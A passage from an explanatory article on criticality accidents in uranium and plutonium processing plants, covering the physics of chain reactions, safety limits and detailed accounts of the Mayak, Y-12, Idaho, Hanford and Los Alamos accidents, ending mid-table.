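# Criticality accidents caused by not knowing the physical state of fissile material

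## How fissile material becomes critical, and why its arrangement matters

A criticality accident is an unplanned nuclear chain reaction in fissile material, such as uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which can sustain a chain reaction with neutrons of any energy. Some of these accidents happened in research laboratories, where physicists deliberately brought material close to a chain reaction. Others happened in plants that dissolve, purify and recover uranium and plutonium, where nobody intends to bring material near that point. The reaction gives off neutrons and gamma rays that can deliver a fatal dose to people within a few metres in less than a second, but it usually does little or no mechanical damage.

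Physicists understood the reaction in the 1940s, and in the 1950s they measured how much uranium or plutonium it requires under a wide range of conditions. But plant staff were often wrong about the physical state of their material, meaning its mass, concentration, chemical form, location and shape in a particular tank or pipe. A change in any of these can make harmless material dangerous.

### The multiplication factor

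When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually splits and releases 2.5 new neutrons on average. Plutonium-239 releases about 3. Each new neutron may split another nucleus, be absorbed without causing fission, or leak out through the surface of the material. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one.

Schlesser (1992), in *Nuclear Criticality Safety*, the manual for a training course at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives a simple example. Of 100 neutrons in some pieces of uranium-235, 50 leak out and the uranium absorbs 50. Four in five absorptions cause fission, so there are 40 fissions, which release an average of 2.5 neutrons each, or 100 in total. Here k is exactly 1 and the system is critical, meaning that the reaction holds steady. With k below 1, a system is subcritical and a chain reaction dies out.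 If someone pushes the pieces closer together so that only 40 neutrons leak, the uranium absorbs 60, and the resulting 48 fissions release 120 neutrons. This raises k to 1.2, so the system is supercritical and the reaction grows, although nobody has added uranium.

How fast a supercritical reaction grows depends on a small minority of neutrons. Almost all neutrons are prompt, meaning they appear at the instant of fission. About 0.7% of the neutrons from uranium-235, and 0.3% of those from plutonium-239, are delayed. They appear seconds or tens of seconds later, when certain fission products decay. Delayed neutrons limit how fast the reaction grows between k = 1, called delayed critical, and prompt critical, the point where prompt neutrons alone can keep the reaction going. Reactivity, the distance from critical, is often given in dollars and cents, with one dollar equal to the interval between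 delayed and prompt critical.

Schlesser gives figures for uranium systems below and above prompt critical. At k = 1.001 the system is 14 cents above critical, and its neutron population takes about 86 seconds to grow by a factor of 2.7. An operator can control growth that slow, and reactors run in this region. At k = 1.017 the system is well above prompt critical. If a prompt neutron lasts a thousandth of a second, which is long even for a solution, the population grows 22,000-fold in one second. In solid metal the neutron lifetime can be 100,000 times shorter. The controllable range above critical is less than one percent wide in k, and a pump or a stirrer can take a vessel straight through it.

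The result is an excursion, a brief surge of fission whose size is given as a number of fissions. The surge ends itself. In a solution, the fission fragments heat the liquid and split water molecules into hydrogen and oxygen, which form tiny bubbles. The liquid expands, its nuclei move further apart, more neutrons leak out, and k falls below 1. Once the bubbles escape and the liquid settles, another surge can follow, and surges can recur until enough liquid has splashed out or boiled away, or somebody drains the vessel. An excursion of 10^17 fissions releases about 3 million joules, enough to warm 30 litres of water by some 25 °C but not to burst a steel tank. The danger is the radiation, which is measured in rads (one rad is 0.01 joule absorbed per kilogram of tissue) or in rem (rads weighted for biological harm). Several hundred rem to the whole body at once is often fatal.

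### Water, surroundings and shape

Water has a larger effect on k than almost anything else in a processing plant. A fission neutron starts at around 13 million metres per second. If it hits a uranium nucleus, it bounces off with nearly all of that speed, but a hydrogen nucleus has about the same mass as the neutron and can take most of its energy in one collision. After a number of such collisions, the neutron is moving at about 2,000 metres per second, and a uranium-235 nucleus is roughly 100 times more likely to absorb it. This slowing is called moderation. A bare sphere of highly enriched uranium metal needs about 50 kg to become critical, according to Schlesser, but a bare sphere of the same uranium mixed with water needs only 1.6 kg of uranium-235.

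Adding water can raise or lower the critical mass, depending on how much is already present. For highly enriched uranium surrounded by a thick layer of water, the critical mass as solid metal is about 22 kg of uranium-235. Mixing in a little water raises this slightly, to 23 kg, because the main effect at first is to push the uranium atoms apart. With further dilution, the moderating effect of the water dominates and the critical mass drops steeply, to a minimum of about 800 g at a concentration near 50 g per litre. Beyond that point, the hydrogen absorbs too many neutrons and the critical mass rises again. Below about 11 g per litre, no quantity of solution can become critical. Plutonium follows the same pattern, with a minimum of about 500 g. Someone who knows only that a solution has become more dilute therefore cannot tell whether it has become safer.

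A vessel's surroundings matter because they can reflect escaping neutrons back into it. Water, concrete, steel and the human body all do this to some degree. As a rule of thumb, Schlesser says, a good reflector on all sides halves the critical mass, or raises k by about a quarter. That is enough to bring a vessel from k = 0.8 to critical without any change to its contents.

The shape of fissile material affects how many neutrons leak out through its surface. A sphere loses the fewest because it has the least surface for its volume. A ball of plutonium metal the size of a baseball is critical under water, but the same metal drawn out into a rod 1 cm thick and nearly 4 metres long would have a k below 0.1.

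For a bare cylinder, a standard approximation that treats all the neutrons as having a single energy (the "one-group" model) puts these influences into one condition for criticality:

k∞ / (1 + M²B²) = 1, with B² = (2.405/R)² + (π/H)²

Here k∞ ("k-infinity") is the multiplication factor in an infinite body of the mixture, from which no neutrons could leak. It depends on the mixture's composition and above all on its concentration. M² is the migration area, a measure of how far a neutron travels between birth and absorption. B² is the buckling, which depends only on the cylinder's radius R and height H. A larger buckling means more leakage.

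If R is small, (2.405/R)² is large whatever the height, so a sufficiently narrow pipe stays subcritical however long it is. If H is small, (π/H)² is large whatever the radius, so a sufficiently thin layer stays subcritical however far it spreads. Since k∞ has an upper limit, there is a pipe width and a layer depth below which the solution cannot become critical at any concentration. For plutonium in water, Schlesser gives the smallest critical pipe diameter as 21 cm when the pipe is bare and 13 cm when it is surrounded by a thick layer of water. The corresponding depths for a layer of solution are 12 cm and 5 cm.

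A hand calculation in Schlesser's manual for a shallow rectangular well shows how sensitive criticality can be to a solution's depth, concentration and surroundings. The well is about 122 cm long, 46 cm wide and 15 cm deep, and holds 85 litres of solution at 30 g of plutonium per litre. That is 2.55 kg of plutonium, five times the minimum critical mass. Without a reflector, the solution is subcritical, because even an infinitely wide layer would have to be 17 cm deep to become critical. When surrounded by thick water, the well loses neutrons at the same rate as a 23-litre sphere. At this concentration a reflected sphere of 18 litres is already critical, so the well is supercritical. Lowering the liquid level by about 2 cm would make it only just critical. Diluting the solution to 20 g per litre instead would make the full well subcritical even when surrounded by water.

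### One kilogram of plutonium in four states

One kilogram of plutonium metal would form a ball less than 5 cm across. A sphere of plutonium in its densest form needs about 5.8 kg to become critical with a thick water reflector and 10.2 kg without one, so the 1 kg ball is far from critical.

One kilogram of plutonium dissolved in nitric acid in a compact 30-litre vessel has a concentration of 33 g per litre. Experimenters at Hanford, the plutonium production site in Washington State, measured a nearly identical case. *Critical Dimensions of Systems Containing 235U, 239Pu, and 233U* (Paxton and Pruvost, 1987) reports that a thin steel sphere of about 30 litres was critical with 0.73 kg of plutonium when surrounded by water, and with 1.20 kg when bare. One kilogram would therefore be subcritical in the bare sphere but well above critical with water around it. The strength of the acid also matters,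 because nitrogen absorbs neutrons. With very strong acid in the sphere, the critical mass under water rose from 0.73 to 1.16 kg, so 1 kg would have been subcritical there too.

The same 30 litres would fill almost 4 metres of a pipe 10 cm wide, which is narrower than the 13 cm that Schlesser gives as the smallest critical width. For thin-walled steel vessels, Paxton and Pruvost add 2.2 cm to the radius to allow for the fall in neutron density at the surface. With that correction, the buckling of the pipe is about five times that of the sphere. The one-group formula then gives a k of about 0.4 in the pipe for a mixture that was exactly critical in the bare sphere, if M² is around 30 square centimetres, a usual value for solutions in water.

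Finally, diluting the kilogram in 200 litres gives a concentration of 5 g per litre. At that concentration, hydrogen absorbs too many neutrons for the reaction to sustain itself in a tank of any size or shape.

Of the four states, only the compact solution can become critical, but a ledger entry of "1 kg plutonium" would be correct for all of them.

### Solvent extraction

Chemical plants routinely move material between such states, mainly by solvent extraction. Operators start with uranium or plutonium dissolved in nitric acid along with impurities, and stir in an organic liquid, usually tributyl phosphate in kerosene. The tributyl phosphate binds to uranium and plutonium nitrates and draws them out of the acid, leaving most of the impurities behind. When the stirring stops, the liquids separate, and the lighter organic phase normally floats on the water-based, or aqueous, phase. The operators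 draw off the organic phase, wash the metal out of it with weak acid or a chemical that loosens the bond, and reuse the solvent.

The process is useful because it concentrates plutonium. If 30 litres of solvent enter the 200-litre tank described above and take up nearly all of the plutonium, the average concentration falls, and a sample from the bottom would contain almost none. But the top layer holds roughly 33 g per litre. In an ordinary drum it would be about 12 cm thick, which is between the depths at which a wide layer of such a solution becomes critical with water on both sides (10 cm) and with none (17 cm). A criticality accident in a plutonium-rich layer of this sort killed an operator at Los Alamos in December 1958.

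### Mass, concentration and geometry limits

Plants rely on a few kinds of control. The US Department of Energy's *Table 7.1. Subcritical, Single Parameter Limits for Plutonium Solutions and Metals* includes limits for plutonium nitrate solution that illustrate the quantities involved. Meeting any one of these limits is meant to be enough to keep a vessel subcritical.

| Control | Limit for plutonium nitrate | What has to be true |
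|---|---|---|
| Mass limit | 0.48 kg | Staff know all the plutonium in the vessel, including what earlier batches left behind |
| Concentration limit | 7.3 g per litre, in any volume | Staff know the concentration in every part of the vessel, and it stays there |
| Favourable geometry | Pipe 15.4 cm across, or layer 5.5 cm thick | The vessel holds the intended kind of material and keeps its shape; the amount does not matter |

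A mass limit protects only if the figure for the mass is right. The person applying it usually calculates the mass from a logbook entry, a laboratory result and a volume reading. None of these includes holdup, the material that stays in equipment after the process stream has passed through. Applying a concentration limit also requires knowing how the material is distributed. A tank that averages 5 g per litre may contain a sediment or a solvent layer at ten times that concentration, and evaporation can raise the whole tank above the limit with no plutonium added.

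Favourable geometry means a vessel so narrow or thin that the intended material cannot become critical in it, however full it is. Enough neutrons leak out to prevent a sustained chain reaction, so safety does not depend on records of how much the vessel holds. Los Alamos stored large volumes of solution in cylinders 15 cm wide for this reason, and Schlesser also describes a flat tank there, 8 cm thick, with bolts through it to stop pressure from making the sides bulge. Such vessels are awkward to mix and clean and cost more per litre of capacity, so plants also kept large ordinary tanks.

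Relying on narrow pipes and vessels still requires knowing what form the material is in and where it is. DOE's limit of 15.4 cm applies to solution. For solid plutonium metal the limiting pipe diameter is 4.4 cm, so a pipe sized for solution might not be safe if a dense solid collected in it. Several narrow vessels can also become critical together if they stand close enough to exchange neutrons. Solution that leaks out is no longer held in a safe shape. Roy Reider, a safety engineer whose talk Schlesser reprints, described a plant where enriched uranium solutions ran through safe pipes and vessels. A supervisor there found that an employee had put a pail under a leaking joint, and put up a sign reading "DANGER — Leaks MUST be Allowed to Drip on the Floor." On the floor the liquid would have spread into a thin layer, but in the pail it was collecting into a shape much closer to a sphere.

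Designers generally combine these controls so that at least two unlikely, independent things must go wrong before an accident can happen. But two controls may not be independent if both depend on the same wrong belief about a tank.

### The accident record

*A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), written jointly by American and Russian specialists, is the standard account and brings together Soviet and Western cases. It describes 22 accidents in processing plants between March 1953 and September 1999: 13 in Russia, seven in the United States, and one each in Britain and Japan. It separately covers another 38 in critical experiments and research reactors, where the operators meant to work at or near the critical point and were usually experts in the physics.

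Nine people died in the 22 processing accidents, and three survivors had limbs amputated. In 18 of the accidents, the vessel stood unshielded in a room where people worked. The accidents damaged no equipment. Twenty-one involved solutions or slurries, and one involved metal ingots. McLaughlin and colleagues found none with powders, and none in transport or storage. The predominance of liquids is consistent with the physics, because their water lowers the critical mass to under a kilogram, and opening a valve can change a liquid's concentration or let it flow into a vessel of a different shape.

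## 1953 to 1962: solution that had moved without anyone knowing

### Mayak, 15 March 1953

The earliest known criticality accident in a processing plant happened at Mayak, the Soviet plutonium production site in the Urals. Workers kept purified plutonium nitrate solution in 15 identical steel vessels, each 40 cm wide and 32 cm high, while they sampled it, diluted it or waited to send it on. Seven vessels stood in a concrete cell and eight in the corridor outside. Two operators moved solution between vessels by connecting a hose by hand and drawing the liquid through with a vacuum pump.

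The plant limited each vessel to 500 g of plutonium. Procedures also required operators to keep vessels 2, 4 and 6 empty so that fewer neutrons passed between the others. Staff were following neither rule. At the start of the shift on Sunday 15 March 1953, the log showed 58 g in vessel 2 and 566 g in vessel 4, and two other vessels in the cell also held more than 500 g. Two deliveries were due, so the operators planned to empty vessels 2 and 4 into vessel 18, which stood in the corridor and was empty according to the log. But somebody had already moved 5 litres from vessel 1 into vessel 18 without recording the transfer.

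| Vessel 18 | Volume (litres) | Plutonium (g) |
|---|---|---|
| From vessel 2 | 10 | 58 |
| From vessel 4 | 16 | 566 |
| Total expected from the log | 26 | 624 |
| Unrecorded solution from vessel 1 | 5 | 224 |
| Actual total | 31 | 848 |
| Critical, by later experiment and calculation | 30 | 825 |

McLaughlin and colleagues print 842 g for the actual total in one table, but its rows add up to 848 g, the figure they give in their text. They give an uncertainty of ±45 g, about twice the amount by which the total exceeds the critical mass, so the close match between the two masses is partly luck. But the expected total was 200 g below critical, so there is little doubt that the unrecorded 5 litres took the total above the critical mass.

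If the operators had kept to 500 g, the extra solution would have brought vessel 18 to at most 724 g, about 100 g less than the mass that went critical. The limit left enough margin for one unrecorded transfer of this size, but the operators used up more than a third of that margin by planning for 624 g.

The operator beside vessel 18 had just disconnected the hose when the solution foamed and gave off gas violently. The vessel was hot to the touch. Neither he nor his colleague in the cell was trained in criticality safety, and neither realised what had happened. They reconnected the hose, moved the solution back to vessel 4, added water and acid to cool it, and divided it between two other vessels. The transfer could have set off a second excursion, but the first had thrown some of the solution into the vacuum system, leaving too little for another. The operators reported nothing and carried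 on with the shift, taking a delivery of 614 g of plutonium into vessel 5.

An investigation began only two days later, when the operator who had stood beside vessel 18 suddenly fell ill. He had received about 1,000 rad, and his colleague about 100 rad. Both the operator's legs were amputated, and he died 35 years later. The investigators put the temperature rise at 60 °C and used it to estimate an excursion of 2 × 10^17 fissions. They established that vessel 1 held 5 litres less than the log showed, but never found out who had moved the solution or when.

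### The Y-12 plant, 16 June 1958

At Mayak a single log entry was missing, whereas at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, several people each had part of the information that would have shown there was uranium in a vessel they believed to be clean. *Accidental Radiation Excursion at the Y-12 Plant* (1958), the investigation by the plant's operator, Union Carbide Nuclear Company, traces the solution from valve to valve.

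Y-12 recovered highly enriched uranium from scrap in Building 9212. The older C-1 wing used many large containers, which staff kept safe by limiting batches and working mostly with dilute solutions. In the five years from 1952, staff in this and other areas of the plant recorded 25 breaches of limits. Most did not come close to criticality, but in 1956 someone poured enriched solution into a large container that could have become critical if the liquid had been slightly deeper. Partly because of this record, the company built a new wing, B-1, where all the vessels were narrow enough to have favourable geometry. The solutions there were concentrated, and the main rule was to keep large containers out. The investigators remarked that even a mop bucket or a desk drawer would probably become critical if filled with some of B-1's solutions.

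In June 1958 the last stage of the B-1 wing, which was to turn uranyl nitrate into a solid fluoride, was not ready. As a temporary measure, a pipe carried the uranyl nitrate solution, made by dissolving uranium in nitric acid, from B-1 to three storage vessels in C-1, where the old equipment could convert it. The solution contained about 50 g of uranium-235 per litre. The three vessels, long pipes 127 mm wide, also had favourable geometry. The B-1 tanks stood about 6 metres higher, so solution ran down whenever the transfer valve, V-1, was open. A second shut-off valve at the B-1 end had been left out to prevent air locks.

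Both wings had stopped for the monthly inventory, in which the uranium had to balance to within a few tenths of one percent. Concentrated solution tended to leave solids behind, so staff took the three C-1 vessels apart, swabbed them out and reassembled them. The joints were then prone to leak, and staff usually tested them by filling the vessels with water. The two wings normally restarted together, but this time B-1 was ready first. It was producing solution again during the shift that began at 11 p.m. on Sunday 15 June, before staff had finished testing C-1.

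At about 1 a.m. the C-1 foreman noticed liquid in a glass standpipe connected to the same pipework and told an operator to drain it. At 5 a.m. he saw liquid there again. After the operator confirmed having drained the standpipe earlier, the foreman found that solution was leaking in through a valve, V-2, and closed it. This stopped the flow into the standpipe, where people could see it, but he did not check V-1. The solution still coming through V-1 then backed up towards the storage vessels and collected in vessel 1-2, because a valve at its lower end, V-3, was open. The foreman knew that B-1 was running. He also believed that C-1 had finished its leak tests the previous Friday, so he had no reason to expect anyone to drain the storage vessels into a drum.

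The shift changed at 7 a.m. The foreman did not log the leak, and accounts conflict on whether he told his successor about it. At 8 a.m. another foreman came on duty to finish the leak tests. He knew that staff had dismantled and cleaned the vessels the week before, and that nothing in C-1 had started up since, so he concluded that the vessels were empty. He therefore saw no need to look at the panel showing their liquid levels, and attached no importance to the position of V-3.

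He did know that B-1 was running, and he told an operator to check V-1. At about 1:30 p.m. the operator reported it closed, then forced the handle tighter to be certain. Tests after the accident showed that V-1 did not leak when fully shut, so it had probably been slightly open until then. The check came too late to keep solution out and could not show how much had already passed. Investigators calculated that amount from the volumes in the system. B-1 had produced about 110 litres since Sunday night, and they found 53 litres in its own tanks and 15 in the glass standpipe, which left roughly 40 litres for vessel 1-2.

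Meanwhile two operators had been testing the other storage vessels, 6-1 and 6-2. They hoisted a 55-gallon (208-litre) drum of water to the floor above and siphoned the water into 6-2. One end of 6-2 leaked, so they opened the valves at the ends of both vessels to let half the water run into 6-1. They then lowered the empty drum and placed it under the drain. At about 1:45 p.m. they opened the drain valve, V-11. Because of the pipe layout, the uranium solution in vessel 1-2 drained into the drum first, followed by the test water from the other two vessels.

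McLaughlin and colleagues, writing four decades later, describe the liquid in the standpipe at 1 a.m. as uranyl nitrate. The 1958 investigators called it wash water and thought that the leak from B-1 began some time between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. If it was already uranium solution at 1 a.m., the night shift had four more hours of warning. McLaughlin and colleagues also say the operators opened two of the valves on vessels 6-1 and 6-2 only when draining the vessels, not earlier to share out the water. The 1958 account is probably more reliable on both points because the investigators interviewed the staff and recorded the valve positions within weeks. Neither difference affects the main sequence, in which V-1 leaked, V-3 was open, and vessel 1-2 drained first.

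Two written rules should have kept the drum away from the drain. One forbade staff to transfer process liquids from a narrow vessel to a large container. The other required them to put cadmium nitrate, which absorbs neutrons, in a large container before collecting dilute liquids in it. Staff thought neither rule applied to a leak test because they believed the vessels were clean and the liquid was only water. That was reasonable if they were right about the contents, but it meant the rules could not protect them if they were wrong. Years of work with large containers in C-1 had also made a drum there look normal.

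All the chemical operators and foremen involved had attended a training session in February or March 1958 on how a chain reaction starts and how to recognise an accident very similar to the one that followed, so ignorance of criticality does not explain what happened. The investigators blamed no single person. They concluded that the accident arose from observable conditions that were "unknown in full to any individual at the time", and that removing any one of several of them would probably have prevented it.

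### Why the water first fed the reaction and then ended it

One of the two operators stayed by the drum while it filled, as was usual in a leak test. He had six years' experience of uranium processing and knew the distinctive yellow of uranyl nitrate. Later tests showed that the liquid took about 15 minutes to reach the critical level, so he would have had time to shut the drain valve. No one has explained why he did not notice the colour. At about 2:05 p.m. he looked into the drum, saw yellow-brown fumes and stepped back. Within seconds there was a blue flash, and then the alarm sounded.

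Callihan and Thomas (1959), in *Accidental Radiation Excursion at the Oak Ridge Y-12 Plant*, estimated that the solution in the drum became critical at 56.2 litres, containing 2.1 kg of uranium-235, in a layer 234.5 mm deep and about 55 cm across. Nobody measured these quantities at the time. They chose these values because they gave a reaction of about the right length and fitted both the operator's recollection that the drum was about one-third full and the pattern of radioactivity that neutrons had left in its wall.

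Another 0.4 kg of uranium-235 entered the drum later, in over 120 litres of liquid. At about 3 g per litre, this liquid was too dilute to become critical by itself in any quantity, but the reactivity rose for about nine minutes as it ran in. The figures below, from Callihan and Thomas, compare the uranium in the drum with the amount that would just be critical in the same volume. The last column ignores the effects of heat and bubbles.

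| Minutes after becoming critical | Depth (cm) | Volume (litres) | Uranium-235 present (kg) | Uranium-235 needed (kg) | Amount above critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 56.2 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 25.1 | 60.1 | 2.11 | 2.04 | 0.75% |
| 5.4 | 27.1 | 65.0 | 2.12 | 2.02 | 1.14% |
| 9.0 | 29.2 | 70.0 | 2.13 | 2.03 | 1.24% |
| 15.3 | 32.8 | 78.7 | 2.16 | 2.15 | 0.75% |
| 20.0 | 35.7 | 85.5 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 0 |

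At first the solution formed a wide, shallow layer that lost many neutrons through its top and bottom. Extra liquid made the layer deeper and more compact, so a smaller share of the neutrons escaped. This more than offset the fall in concentration from 37 to 30 g per litre, so the mass needed for criticality dropped from 2.10 kg to just over 2.0 kg. With further dilution, the hydrogen in the water absorbed a growing share of the neutrons. After about nine minutes this loss outweighed the gain from the better shape, and the reaction died out at about 25 g per litre.

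The calculation assumes that all the liquid entering after the critical point had the same concentration, which Callihan and Thomas called somewhat unrealistic. Investigators also ran a cadmium solution and water through the actual pipes to imitate how the two liquids had mixed, but could not match the results to the uranium concentrations needed for criticality. Still, the calculated duration of 20 minutes agrees well with the 21 minutes recorded by a radiation detector in another building about 430 metres away.

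In that recording, the first surge drove the pen off the scale, and a second did so 15 seconds later, about as long as gas bubbles would take to escape from the solution. The power then swung up and down until 2.8 minutes after the start, when it fell sharply, probably because the solution had begun to boil. A weaker reaction continued for about 18 more minutes. Callihan and Thomas used the fission products in the solution to estimate a total of 1.3 × 10^18 fissions. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute only about 6 × 10^16 of these to the first surge. The reaction threw no liquid out of the drum.

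Union Carbide Nuclear Company called it very fortunate that the operator left the drain valve open as he ran, because the water still flowing in ended the reaction. But its investigators also thought that the excursion might have been milder with no water at all. The drum would then have held solution at about 50 g per litre, and boiling off a little liquid would have raised this to 54 g per litre, at which 2.5 kg of uranium-235 in a drum of that width is subcritical. Someone at the drum could not have known whether more water would help or harm without knowing the mass and concentration of the uranium in it.

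### The doses and the replica experiment

Eight people received significant doses: 461, 428, 413, 341, 298, 86.5, 86.5 and 28.8 rem. The operator at the drum received the highest dose and survived because he left at once. Two mechanics left by a route that took them closer to the drum, though later calculations suggested that this made little difference to their doses. All eight left hospital within about six weeks. Twenty-nine years after the accident, five were still alive, two had died at 14.5 and 17.5 years, and McLaughlin and colleagues could not trace the eighth.

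None of the eight wore a dosimeter that could give these figures, because the area normally had very little radiation. Their doses come from a replica of the accident that staff at Oak Ridge National Laboratory set up two days later. They brought a solution to criticality in an arrangement close to that in the drum and measured the neutrons and gamma rays it gave off. Then they exposed a burro, chosen because its body is about as thick as a man's, to a neutron dose of 48 rad. Neutrons turn some of the ordinary sodium in blood into radioactive sodium-24, so they could measure in the burro's blood how much sodium-24 corresponded to a known dose.

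The operator's blood contained twice as much sodium-24 per millilitre as the burro's, which put his neutron dose at 96 rad. In the replica, the gamma dose was 3.3 times the neutron dose. The physicists lowered the ratio to 2.8 because the replica ran at steady power and the drum had reacted in bursts. At that ratio, his gamma dose was 269 rad and his total dose was 365 rad. They counted the neutron dose double for its greater biological effect, which gave 461 rem. A separate calculation using the men's blood but not the burro's gave about 355 rem. The two methods agree on which men were badly exposed, but the doses could easily be off by a quarter.

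Union Carbide Nuclear Company recommended keeping large portable containers out of such areas as far as possible and making communication between shifts more formal. McLaughlin and colleagues state that the plant was running again within three days. According to the original investigation, most of the recovery facilities restarted by 19 June, but C-1 did not return to normal operation until 23 June.

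### Idaho and Hanford, 1959 to 1962

The vessels at Y-12 were narrow enough to keep the solution subcritical as long as it stayed in them. Three other American accidents, all described by McLaughlin and colleagues, also began when solution left the place its safeguards were designed for.

The first was on 16 October 1959 at the Idaho Chemical Processing Plant, which recovered uranium from used reactor fuel. The plant stored concentrated uranyl nitrate, with about 170 g of uranium per litre, in banks of pipes 125 mm wide and 3 metres long. A line led from these to a large waste tank. The designers had looped the line 60 cm above the top of the pipes so that solution could not drain into the tank by gravity. Staff believed that only a deliberate act could send solution through the line.

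That night the operators blew air through the pipes to mix the solution before sampling it. The pressure gauge on one bank did not work, so the operator opened the air valve until he had indirect signs that air was flowing. The air apparently came on so hard that it pushed the liquid about 1.2 metres up to the top of the loop, and the liquid began to siphon into the waste tank at 13 litres a minute. About 200 litres, carrying 34 kg of uranium, flowed into a tank that already held some 600 litres of water. The tank was about 2.7 metres wide and lay on its side, so the mixture spread in a broad, shallow layer. The large volume and long reaction led to 4 × 10^19 fissions, some 30 times as many as at Y-12, and they boiled away nearly half the liquid.

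Thick shielding protected everyone from the direct radiation, but two people received doses of 50 and 32 rem from radioactive gases and particles as they left the building. The plant had fitted anti-siphon devices to tanks in regular use but not to this seldom-used bank, and the operators were unfamiliar with its valves.

On 25 January 1961 the same plant had another accident, on its fifth day of operation after a shutdown of nearly a year. It happened in an evaporator, which concentrated uranium solution by boiling off water. The solution was supposed to stay in a section 130 mm wide. Above that was a head about 600 mm wide, where vapour separated from droplets, and an overflow line just below the head was meant to keep any large amount of solution out. Shortly before the accident, staff had used compressed air to clear a blocked line. The investigators thought a bubble of this air had most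 likely forced much of the 40 litres of available solution, at about 200 g of uranium per litre, past the overflow and into the head.

The reaction lasted a few minutes at most and produced about 6 × 10^17 fissions. Shielding again protected the staff, and no one received more than 0.06 rem. The investigators could not establish how much solution had entered the head or what shape it took. They criticised the condition of the equipment and poor communication between operators about valve positions. The operators had not known that high-pressure air was still in the system. The liquid probably moved within moments, whereas at Mayak and Y-12 solution collected for hours while the staff held a mistaken belief.

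The accident at Hanford on 7 April 1962 occurred in Recuplex, a solvent extraction plant built as a pilot and later used for production. Staff were cleaning the floor of an enclosure that held extraction equipment, and had run a temporary line from it to a 69-litre transfer tank about 46 cm wide. McLaughlin and colleagues offer a plausible sequence but do not rule out others. A product tank overflowed into the enclosure, leaving solution with about 45 g of plutonium per litre on the floor and in a sump. An operator, against orders, opened a valve that let the solution rise through the temporary line into the transfer tank. Later, 10 to 30 litres of much more dilute solution entered the tank and, perhaps with some mixing or loss of air bubbles, made its contents supercritical. The added liquid had only 0.118 g of plutonium per litre, or less than 4 g in total, so nearly pure water may have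 brought about criticality, as in the Y-12 drum.

Three of the 22 people in the building received significant doses, of 110, 43 and 19 rem. The tank remained supercritical for 37.5 hours at slowly falling power and produced 8 × 10^17 fissions. The staff sent in a small remote-controlled robot with a television camera and a directional gamma detector instead of people. It located the tank, read meters and operated valves.

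Witness accounts did not fully agree with the technical findings, so the investigators never settled what had set off the reaction. How it ended is also uncertain. In 1963 a researcher named Clayton suggested that heat and radiation had changed a layer of organic solvent in the tank into a denser liquid. This liquid would have carried plutonium down into a pipe at the bottom, where the plutonium contributed little to the reaction. Staff did find such a liquid in the pipe, loaded with plutonium. McLaughlin and colleagues regard the explanation as consistent but hard to verify. The company had already received approval for a replacement plant, and Recuplex never ran again.

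## December 1958: the plutonium-rich layer that killed Cecil Kelley

On 30 December 1958, six months after the accident at Y-12, the Los Alamos plutonium plant in New Mexico was taking inventory. Cecil Kelley, a 38-year-old chemical operator, switched on the stirrer in a steel tank and received a fatal dose of radiation within seconds. The tank held more than 30 times as much plutonium as staff expected, and nearly all of it had collected in the upper of two layers. The same amount would have been subcritical if it had been spread evenly through the liquid.

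The Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory (1959) published its findings seven weeks later as *Nuclear-Critical Accident at the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory on December 30, 1958*. Roy Reider, who co-wrote it with three others, also told the story of the pail under the leaking joint.

### What the tank normally held

This part of the plant recovered plutonium from "lean" residues, such as slag and crucibles from metal-making. Operators dissolved the residues and concentrated the plutonium by solvent extraction. The solutions typically contained less than 0.1 g of plutonium per litre, which was dilute enough for operators to process them in large ordinary tanks.

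As the solvent was used, heat, nitric acid and alpha particles from the plutonium broke down its tributyl phosphate into related compounds that bound plutonium tightly. To clean the solvent, operators mixed it with caustic soda. This turned the plutonium-rich compounds into solids but also left the solvent and water as an emulsion, a stable mixture of fine droplets. Adding acid separated the emulsion. The solvent could then be reused, and the solids went to the filters.

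Operators treated solvent in an 850-litre tank in Room 218. The last batch to leave the tank before the accident was 549 litres of treated solvent containing 2.9 g of plutonium.

### How the plutonium reached the tank

For the annual inventory, staff had stopped the normal flow through the area and were emptying and cleaning each vessel to find out how much plutonium it contained. The standard procedure was to send the solids and slurry from each vessel separately to the filters, where staff removed the solids, sampled them for analysis and processed them in equipment with favourable geometry. If solids would not flow, staff had to open the vessel and take them out. They also had to keep slurries away from the solvent, partly to prevent criticality and partly because their fine silicates produced stubborn emulsions.

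Material from two vessels bypassed the filters. One was a tank with about 9 kg of solids at the bottom. Staff stirred these up with 190 litres of water, moved the slurry into a collecting tank and then flushed in the remaining solids. The other was an evaporator holding about 420 litres of concentrated liquid. The first 380 litres filled the filter feed tank, and the last 38 litres, also a slurry, went into the collecting tank.

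On past experience, the liquids in the collecting tank should have contained about 97 g of plutonium in total.

| Liquid in the collecting tank | Volume (litres) | Expected plutonium (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Aqueous solution used to wash plutonium out of solvent | 1,210 | 30 |
| Acidified caustic from solvent treatment | 380 | 40 |
| Solvent | 57 | 1 |
| Special recovery solution | 8 | 4 |
| Rinse water | 246 | 10 |
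| Liquid from the evaporator | 38 | 12 |
| Total | about 1,940 | 97 |

These figures leave out the plutonium in the solids, which the investigators later estimated at 3.4 kg. Staff transferred about 1,790 litres of the aqueous liquid to two other vessels. This liquid contained 231 g of plutonium, more than twice the amount expected in the whole tank. They moved the remaining 150 litres or so, including the solvent, into the tank in Room 218, and used 49 litres of concentrated nitric acid to wash out the solids at the bottom.

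After each transfer, staff blew air through the liquid to mix it. The mixing brought the plutonium-rich solids into close contact with acid and solvent, and the solvent took up the plutonium. The tank in Room 218 already held 303 litres of emulsion from an earlier solvent treatment. The acid broke this emulsion and released more solvent, which extracted most of the plutonium still in the solids. Once the air stopped, the liquids separated in about two and a half minutes.

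### Two layers

After the accident, the investigators had to empty the tank without knowing where the plutonium was inside it. They set up ten cylinders, 13 or 15 cm wide, about 30 metres away. From behind a shield, they used a 3-metre handle to open the tank's bottom valve, then drew the liquid into the cylinders by vacuum. They analysed it in 9-litre lots.

| Contents of the tank in Room 218 | Volume (litres) | Plutonium (kg) | Concentration (g per litre) |
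|---|---|---|---|
| Organic layer, on top | 160 | 3.27 | 20.4 |
| Aqueous layer, below | 331 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Suspended solids | – | 0.06 | – |
| Whole tank, if fully mixed | 491 | 3.37 | 6.9 |

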